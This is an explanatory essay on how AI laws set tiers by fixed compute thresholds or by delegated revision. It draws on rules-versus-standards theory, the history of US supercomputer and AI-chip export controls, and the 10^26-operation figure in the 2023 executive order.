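# Fixed thresholds and delegated reclassification in AI law

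## Rules, standards and thresholds that have to move

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) treat some systems more strictly than others. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes aimed at the companies that build the largest ones. Such a law needs a test for sorting systems into tiers, and the legislature has roughly three options. It can write a number into the statute, such as an amount of computing power. It can state a purpose, such as catching models that could cause severe harm, and leave officials and courts to decide which models fit. Or it can let another body, usually an agency or ministry, set the number and change it as the technology changes.

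Legal theorists would call the number a rule and the purpose a standard. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while an official or a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, Korobkin (2000) contrasts a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable", which is a standard. Most laws fall between the two. If judges often excuse speeding for reasons nobody could predict, the speed limit starts to work like a standard. If a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and courts come to treat any apartment without heating as a breach, that part of the standard has become a rule.

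A threshold is a numerical rule that places a system or developer in a stricter legal tier when a measurable value exceeds a set level. The most common threshold in AI law is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers). A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable models of its time; several US laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

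Training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that legislators use in place of what they care about. A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases outside the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases within it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock published by the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates both faults with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because many vehicles burn no diesel. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not attached to vehicles. A proxy with either fault can still be worth using. Some people drive safely above 55 miles per hour and others dangerously below it, but most places accept these errors because a posted limit of 55 is much easier to follow and enforce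 than "drive safely".

### What each form costs

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) sets out the economic comparison that most later work builds on. Rules usually cost more to create because the lawmaker has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use because people deciding how to act have to guess what the standard requires, and a judge or official has to work it out again for each past act. People can also find out what a rule requires at less cost, which makes them more likely to follow it.

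Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* restates the simplest version of the model, in which nobody takes legal advice. The legislature compares the one-time cost of writing the rule with the expected cost of enforcing the standard, which is the cost per case multiplied by the expected number of cases. If writing the rule costs more, the legislature should enact a standard. Fuller versions add the price of legal advice and the gain when people who would never pay for advice on a vague duty look up a clear one and take better precautions.

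Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply to each case. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 5*n*. The totals are equal when 4*n* = 80, at 20 cases. The standard is cheaper below that number, and the rule is cheaper above it.

All this assumes that the rule stays good once written. If the legislature has to rewrite it every year at a cost of 100, and officials also have to renew their guidance on the standard every year at a cost of 20, the rule needs 20 cases a year to break even. If the standard needs no renewal, the rule needs 25 cases in every year after the first. The next comparison assumes a standard that needs no renewal and adds up the costs over five years for two kinds of AI law, one that reaches ten frontier models a year and one that reaches two hundred systems a year.

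| Cases a year | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Standard written once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 550 | 270 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 5,020 |

If a law covers two hundred systems a year, a rule is far cheaper than a standard whether its threshold lasts one year or two, and would be worth writing even if the threshold went out of date every two months. If a law covers ten models a year, the choice depends on how long the threshold lasts. One that lasts two years covers 20 cases and breaks even, while one that is out of date in twelve months isn't worth drafting. Laws on frontier models are in the second situation, since few companies train such models and the technology moves quickly.

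A legislature might let an agency revise the threshold to keep a rule's low cost per case without passing a new statute each time the technology shifts. Suppose, with the other figures unchanged, that an agency can revise the threshold for 30, where a new statute would cost 100. With ten models a year, the rule still costs 110 in the first year, but only 40 in each later year, against 50 for the standard. Over five years the two totals are equal, at 270, and from the sixth year the rule costs less overall.

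The underlying difficulty is that the right answer to the same facts changes over time, which Korobkin calls "chronological heterogeneity". A safety device may be too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it will then be wrong until someone amends it, while a duty to take cost-justified precautions is right in both years. The worked example includes the cost of writing and applying a threshold but not the loss from models that an outdated threshold puts in the wrong tier, so it makes any rule that the legislature leaves unrevised look better than it is.

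Posner doubts that legislatures could use the model as more than a checklist. To choose between a rule and a standard, they would need to know, among other things, the probability of harm, the price of legal advice and the cost of enforcement. Gathering this information costs money, so they would first have to decide whether it was worth gathering, which would itself require information, and so on without end. A legislature that did have all the figures would know enough to write the rule outright. Posner observes that in practice legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes, including foreign ones. In AI law, too, one jurisdiction's threshold can easily become the next one's starting point, whether or not anyone has estimated its costs.

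### Who moves first

Kaplow assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) drop that assumption in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. In their model, a regulator wants firms to take a precaution that brings the public a fixed benefit. The precaution costs some firms less than the benefit is worth and others more, and only the firm itself knows which. A regulator who writes a rule has to guess the mix of firms beforehand, while one who relies on a standard lets the firms act, watches what they do, and then sets the requirement. Firms that did too little must then retrofit at extra cost, and firms that did too much have wasted money.

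A regulator can learn from watching what firms do before it sets a requirement. Kotowski and colleagues illustrate this mainly with the capital that banks must hold as a cushion against losses. When there are many small banks, no single one can sway the requirement, and the regulator can learn a good deal about their costs from the spread of their choices. A single large bank, however, may deliberately hold little capital if retrofitting is expensive, because it knows the regulator will then find that requiring more is no longer worth the cost. In that case the regulator would have done better to announce the figure first. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that rules are immune to this sort of manipulation, although they also find cases in which a standard yields enough information to make some manipulation worth accepting.

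Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which puts AI regulation closer to the case of the one large bank. A developer that has already spent heavily on a model with weak safeguards is well placed to argue that stricter ones would now be unreasonable. This supports fixing the threshold in advance, but the argument weakens if the threshold can move. In the paper's model, the regulator sets the rule once, before anyone acts, and enforces it perfectly. If an agency resets a threshold every year, large developers have a reason to shape what they do this year, because it becomes evidence for next year's threshold. The paper's model also favours standards when the regulator is very unsure what to require, and that uncertainty is at least as characteristic of AI as the small number of firms. The paper therefore does not settle which form is better here, but it identifies a drawback of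 flexibility that Kaplow's version leaves out.

Korobkin adds that people depart from rational calculation in several ways, including self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts in one's own favour. In experiments Korobkin cites, people who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit tended to think the same facts favoured their own side. Economic analysis had predicted that a vague duty would mostly make cautious people hold back too much. Self-serving bias has the opposite effect, because drivers, for example, tend to think their own speed is reasonable. It also leads to more lawsuits, because both sides expect to win. A developer who has to judge whether its own model is "dangerous" is open to the same bias, and a compute threshold leaves much less room for it.

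Hindsight bias affects the people who apply the law. Once an accident has happened, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so they may find fault with precautions that were sensible at the time. Korobkin argues that errors in applying a standard may therefore lean towards over-inclusion, whereas economists had assumed they would fall evenly on both sides. This would reduce the accuracy advantage that standards are supposed to have.

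Rules have their own weakness, because people can adjust their behaviour to stay just within them. If a town bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, a selfish neighbour can play music at 99 decibels beside a bedroom window. Similarly, an AI developer can stop a training run just short of the threshold. Korobkin's survey of the economics offers no formula for choosing between rules and standards, and suggests that the choice itself may be better guided by a standard than by a rule.

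### Compute as a proxy for a proxy

Compute became the usual measure for thresholds in AI law largely because a developer can know it early. Training compute is essentially the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. A hypothetical run on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second in total and pass 10^26 operations after about 58 days. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

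In principle, outsiders can also check the figure, using the data centre owner's records of chips and running time, but they seldom have the means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to confirm a reported total, or to detect a developer that had split a run across reporting boundaries or used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

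A more fundamental weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure risk only indirectly. Koessler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for its risk, and that compute is an even less direct one. Compute is used to predict capability because of scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. The risk from a given capability then depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. A compute threshold is therefore subject to error both in predicting capability from compute and in inferring risk from capability.

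Proxies with fewer weaknesses than this one have failed. Winter and Bullock call such failures "governance misspecification", and their cases show how ordinary the causes are. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which put a royalty on devices that make digital copies of music. The drafters expected digital audio tape to dominate home recording, and they defined the covered recordings to exclude anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied its files from a hard drive, though the court recognised that this reading would deprive the Act of most of its effect.

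In 2011 Nevada passed the first American statute on driverless cars, but it defined autonomous vehicles too broadly. The definition covered any car that could briefly control itself, including ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition.

A compute threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so runs below the threshold produce more capable models. Winter and Bullock cite an image-recognition task on which the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. They conclude that any well-drawn compute threshold is likely to develop both faults soon after it takes effect.

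Developers can also raise a model's performance by using more compute at inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the thresholds in existing instruments and found that none takes inference into account. Two deployments of the same model therefore fall into the same tier even if one has seconds to work on a problem and the other has days, and no adjustment of the number would change that.

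Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this but dispute its implications. In a 2024 critique, the researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that the critique misjudges what a threshold can and should do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes that role as pre-selection, in which the threshold identifies models that might be dangerous so that they can receive closer scrutiny, such as capability evaluations and incident monitoring. On this view, including a harmless model is tolerable, since its developer only has to do some extra tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is harder to excuse, because it may never be examined more closely. This defence is convincing if someone keeps the threshold up to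 date, but much less so otherwise.

### Five ways to move a line

Reclassification here means moving an AI system from one legal tier to another, either by changing the criteria or by deciding that system's case individually. Legislatures can provide for it in five main ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

Unless a statute provides another way to change its threshold, only the legislature that passed it can change the number, as Nevada's did. This keeps the choice with elected representatives and gives developers a threshold they can plan around, but it is slow, and the old threshold applies, however badly it fits, until a new law passes.

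Under delegated amendment, the statute sets an initial number, or none, and empowers an agency or minister to change it. In the EU this is usually done through a delegated act, by which the European Commission amends non-essential parts of a law under a power granted by that law. An agency with such a power can respond to evasion. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to export certain advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, modified two of its products to fall outside the controls and kept selling there. About a year later the department issued a new rule that covered the modified chips. That was quick compared with amending a statute, but it still left time for a year of sales. US agencies must ordinarily publish a proposal and take public comments before a rule can bind anyone. If an agency doesn't use its power to amend, the old number stays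 in force.

Designation lets an authority move an individual model or firm across a threshold without changing the threshold itself. It suits models that are dangerous despite modest compute, which a compute threshold alone would miss. It can also exempt a model above the threshold when the statute treats the threshold as a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the classification holds unless the regulated party shows that it should not. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models has this form. Like a standard, designation requires someone to investigate each case, and it brings back the opportunity for strategic behaviour that Kotowski and colleagues describe. With ten models a year, these drawbacks may well be manageable.

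Automatic indexing ties the line to something that moves by itself, as some tax codes tie their brackets to inflation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best current performers across a wide range of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar test: a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. Such a line keeps pace without amendment, but it tracks a model's relative position, and danger may not depend on that. If progress slowed, few new models would outperform the year-old ones and the tier would nearly empty, even though the models outside it were as capable as before. Indexing also gives up some of the predictability that makes a rule attractive, because a developer starting a long training run cannot know where its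 rivals will have moved the line by the time the run finishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

Expiry works through a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is the only one of the five under which supporters of a law lose it if the legislature does nothing. This forces a fresh look at the law, but the law may lapse because the legislature was busy with something else.

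Periodic review, a duty to reassess a law's criteria at set intervals, often accompanies these mechanisms and is easy to mistake for one of them, but the criteria stay the same unless the reviewer also has power to change them. Winter and Bullock report that agencies often treat existing review duties as box-checking, though many experts still recommend reviews done well. They also suggest that legislatures state a law's purpose in its text, so that reviewers and courts can check whether the proxy serves it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures lose their meaning once people start optimising for them, so regulators who keep replacing worn-out measures will always be behind. It argues that oversight should be able to detect when its own instruments are failing.

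*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the widely held view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking, and argues that hasty law is the greater threat. Even if that is right, a legislature still has to decide what to do about the thresholds it has already enacted. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold that only a few models could reach when it was set covers more developers every year, without any new vote.

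### How specific each layer should be

The choice between precision and flexibility arises for a tier's duties as well as for its boundary. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) approaches this choice by distinguishing three layers: legislation, agency regulation, and voluntary industry standards. These industry standards are technical specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, not "standards" in Kaplow's sense, which the paper calls "principles". Each layer fills in the one above it, so a statute will normally be more abstract than the regulations made under it, and those regulations more abstract than an industry specification.

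Their method has two steps. The first is to set a limit on how specific a requirement should be at any layer. Precision is justified when regulators understand the risk and it is clear which behaviour reduces it, when companies badly need certainty, and when companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. The second is to decide who should supply the detail, based on each body's expertise and incentives, how often the requirement will need updating, how hard it would be for that body to update it, and whether the body above can supervise the delegation or take it back.

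Schuett and colleagues apply this to nine safety practices from a list that the UK government published in 2023. For most of them, they recommend keeping requirements abstract at all three layers. A statute could require developers to have a policy that ties stronger safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities, in about as much detail as the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It should not name those capabilities, because experts disagreed about them and the companies held most of the knowledge. On misuse, an industry standard could set an objective, such as a given level of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, without prescribing a technique. Reporting is the main exception, because legislators could already list the categories of information that developers must hand over.

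The overall proposal is to start with broad principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, urgently build up regulators' expertise, and add rules as good practice emerges. Regulation can also move in the other direction. US nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and has moved towards principles since the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues say their advice depends on assumptions, including that regulators lack expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They add that a reader who rejects these assumptions should prefer more rules. The strategic problem that Kotowski and colleagues identified is another reason for doubt. Under broad principles, a few large developers act first and the regulator responds,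 which lets a firm gain by doing too little. Close supervision from the start would reduce that advantage, but only if the regulator has enough staff to do it.

A regime based on principles also needs a threshold. Schuett and colleagues want their demanding regime to apply only to companies that develop frontier systems, with lighter treatment for the great majority, so someone has to decide which companies those are. Their second step offers some guidance on who should decide. A body that can easily correct the threshold should set it if it needs frequent correction. This counts against the legislature, which is usually slower than agencies or industry bodies. It may also count against industry bodies, since they often work by consensus among many parties and their members may have an interest in where the threshold falls. That leaves the agency, provided the legislature can supervise the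 power it has delegated and, if necessary, take it back.

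## The supercomputer export threshold of the 1990s

The United States gave its executive branch a supervised power of this kind over supercomputer exports long before the current AI laws. A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon, so American companies needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell fast machines to certain countries. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, using a formula called composite theoretical performance. MTOPS measures how fast a machine can run regardless of the task, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

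In 1992 the department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Few supercomputers existed then, and American firms made almost all of them. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 threshold.

From January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, could buy supercomputers without a licence, while tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost none. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The first tier 3 limits were 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability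 Office (GAO).

The table shows the general limit before 1996 and the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from then on. Its last column shows a separate duty to notify the government, which Congress added in 1997. The figures up to 2000 come from these two reports and from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The later figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), a Federal Register notice (2002), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

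| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Advance notice required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | none |
| 1994 | 1,500 | none |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | none |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from March 2001 |
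| January 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure), from April 2006 | the same |

### Congress adds a waiting period

Problems soon emerged with the lighter treatment of civilian buyers. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, which it installed at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

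In November 1997 Congress wrote its own threshold into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Section 1211, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the arms control agency then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could change the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, every militarily significant use the computers could have, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new figure took effect 180 days after the report without needing Congress's approval, though Congress could pass a law against it in that time.

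The wait applied only to the notice level. The department's own regulations set the licence level for civilian buyers, and the President could raise it at once. In July 1999 the licence level rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, while the notice level stayed at 2,000 until the following January. By October 1999 single processors from AMD and Motorola exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a company could not ship some ordinary desktop computers to India or Israel without notifying the government and waiting ten days. The delays also began to overlap. When the President raised the licence level to 85,000 in January 2001, the notice level was still 12,500 because the increase announced the previous August had not yet taken effect. The notice level rose to 28,000 on 26 February and to 85,000 on 20 March.

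In February 2000 President Clinton asked Congress to cut the wait to a month, arguing that the controls had to keep pace with technology (White House, 2000). That October Congress cut the wait to 60 days for future changes.

The wait blocked none of the increases in the table and mostly added paperwork and delay. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries, and only 141 needed a licence. The act may have done more through another provision, which required officials to check on computers after shipment. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) found that Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 checks due on exports from fiscal year 1998. Another check, still unfinished, had detected the possible diversion of two computers to a military user.

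### GAO's objections

GAO reviewed the justifications submitted under the reporting duty and repeatedly found them inadequate. In 1999 the President told Congress that computers of every speed had military uses, so no speed was harmless. The administration had instead raised the limit above the speed of machines it considered too widely available to control. GAO objected that nobody had assessed the effect on national security, which the act required, or defined the key terms. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-sponsored study had identified for computers up to the new limit. Defense officials told GAO that they had relied on that study because they lacked the resources to do their own review.

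GAO's most detailed criticism concerned the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which its report *Export Controls* (2002) traced to a letter from an industry coalition. Companies had told officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Demand was also small. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

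Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department conceded that the report had gaps but thought they made no difference, because countries could now link ordinary computers to get the same computing power.

### Why a higher number was not enough

The State Department's point about linked computers, known as clusters, applied to the whole system of export controls. By 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the 28,000 limit the President set the following year. Each part was below the limit, so a buyer could import the parts freely. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped, since the buyer could add more machines, and a limit low enough to catch the parts would have required licences for personal computers. However, staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that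 clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a stand-alone supercomputer.

MTOPS also ranked individual machines badly. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine retrieved data from memory or moved it between processors. The formula counted the short operations that cheap chips used for multimedia, which could overstate those chips' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

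By 2000 GAO, the industry and the government's own experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing. Section 1211, however, let the President set a new "composite theoretical performance level" but not replace the measure. In January 2001 Clinton favoured ending the hardware controls, but kept them because the act required them, and urged the next administration to seek repeal. In July 2002 the Commerce Secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate" MTOPS. The House of Representatives voted down a repeal in May 2003, by 217 to 207. Meanwhile, the administration kept using a measure it knew was faulty, and in 2002 it more than doubled the limit. Besides the legal obstacle, every alternative that experts proposed either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

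The replacement, adjusted peak performance, came in 2006. It counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific computing relies on, and multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or weighted trillions of operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 unweighted teraflops, and any other machine above 2.5.

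The administration made this change without a new statute. The President reported the 0.75 limit to Congress as an adjustment under section 1211, although the section's wording had not changed since 2000. Days earlier, McLoughlin and Fergusson had noted that the new measure might need congressional approval. Either Evans had read the power too narrowly in 2002, or the 2006 change stretched it. In either case, officials who believed they could change only the number changed nothing else.

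AI legislation can have the same problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute figures but not the rest of the definition. The agency could have adjusted the figures as computing got cheaper, but it could not have adapted the definition to a shift from training compute to inference.

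The new measure still did not stop clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit with Chinese clusters in mind and focused on specialised machines that it thought it could still control. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine why officials chose 0.75 over other values. It also reports that 28 of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions would no longer need a licence.

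### Adaptation or retreat

On one view, the government adapted the threshold successfully. Commercial computers improved greatly, and it raised the limit often enough to avoid spending its time on office computers. From July 1999 it was committed to reviewing the limit every six months. On another view, the government gave in to the companies it regulated. The CCIA (2000), a computer industry association, had urged it to raise the limit to 12,300 MTOPS and welcomed the change as "a temporary reprieve". Two years later, an industry letter prompted the largest increase.

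The 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS roughly matched a computer with eight Intel Pentium III processors, due in mid-2000. The 2002 limit was about fifteen times higher and matched a server with 32 Itaniums. Faster chips explain only part of the increase, since the performance of a single processor rose a little less than fourfold, from about 1,750 MTOPS to 6,500. The other factor of four came from the choice to treat a 32-processor machine as ordinary, instead of one with eight.

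The 1999 increase looks like adaptation, since some single processors already exceeded the old notice level, but the 2002 increase looks more like retreat, because the machines that justified it were barely on sale. The United States had acted in 2002 without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls and had a common limit of 28,000. Still, the partners adopted the new US figure of 190,000 that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

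Both views assume that the limit should follow the market. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, rather than on the military work such computers could do. Yet in 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. A limit that follows the market therefore has the same weakness as an indexed threshold, because it can rise above the level at which computers become militarily useful.

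Some figures went unchanged despite frequent revisions to the rules. One provision on licence processing stayed at 500 MTOPS through several rounds of increases because officials had repeatedly overlooked it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted. Another control, aimed at countries that supported terrorism, still started at 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a 1980s chip.

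### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 under a newer statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which left the choice of measure to the executive. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The A800, one of the modified chips that Nvidia continued to sell in China, had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

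The October 2023 rule kept the 4,800 threshold and dropped the data-exchange criterion, which brought the A800 under export controls. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling several smaller chips instead of a large one. The department changed the measure within about a year, whereas replacing MTOPS took more than five years after GAO reported broad agreement that it was needed.

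The department could also move quickly once it had decided. US agencies must ordinarily wait 30 days between publishing a rule and putting it into force, but export controls are exempt. The department used this exemption for its chip limits, which took effect eight days after publication in 2022 and 23 days after publication in 2023. The supercomputer rules of 2001 and 2002 had relied on a similar exemption, so Congress's 1997 act caused the entire wait in those years. No such act covered the chip criteria, so the department could change them without first sending Congress a report on availability, military uses and security.

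Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored below the 2023 limits but had fast memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, but a few months later the government agreed to grant licences. The 2023 criteria were still in place in January 2026, but the department relaxed its licensing policy for chips above them. It had refused licences to sell such chips to China by default, and now agreed to consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. This made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence.

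## The 2023 US executive order and the ageing of the 10^26 figure

In October 2023, the month of the revised chip rule, President Biden gave the Commerce Department similarly broad discretion over AI models. Executive Order 14110 (2023) required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that suited a wide range of uses and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

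Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. But a company planning a training run can't know whether the finished model will meet a definition like this one. The order therefore told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

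The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations alone decided who had to report. A company did not have to report a model that met every part of the broad definition but used 9 × 10^25 operations, yet it did have to report a harmless model just above the threshold. The passage that sets the figure gives no reason for it. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), 10^26 has no strong technical basis, and no model on the market had crossed it when Biden signed the order.

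### What Commerce proposed

The department first sent the leading developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. A separate survey would cover biological models.

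Commerce's proposal kept the 10^26 figure but changed other parts of the test. The placeholder for clusters had applied only to machines in a single data centre. The proposal dropped that condition, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. It also raised the minimum speed of the network connecting the machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and defined training to include fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Officials who had treated the supercomputer statute as a power to change only a number could not make changes of this kind.

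The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected that number to grow with the industry, but said its own updates to the conditions might limit the growth. Officials apparently expected the threshold to rise.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the proposal appeared. Biden had relied on existing powers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, so Trump could end the scheme without a vote in Congress. A statute would have been harder to undo, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes this point about statutory definitions in general. The power to replace the placeholder figure ended with the order, but the same figure appears in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules described in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and in the later laws of California,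 New York and Illinois.

### Larger training runs

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. The largest known run in October 2023 was for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that it took roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, those chips would have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or about 2 × 10^25 at a third of full speed, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

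If the largest run uses *C* operations and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a threshold *T* after log(*T*/*C*) ÷ log(*g*) years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run had to grow fivefold to get from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26, which takes 12 months at fivefold annual growth and 14 months at fourfold. Counting from October 2023, it would have crossed the threshold between October and December 2024.

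The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed the threshold was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The calculation is off by only a few months, partly by luck. The range for GPT-4 gives crossing dates from May 2024 to June 2025, and counting from GPT-4's release instead of October 2023 would move every date seven months earlier. Still, anyone who knew the growth rate in 2023 could have seen that the threshold was only a year or two ahead of the largest run.

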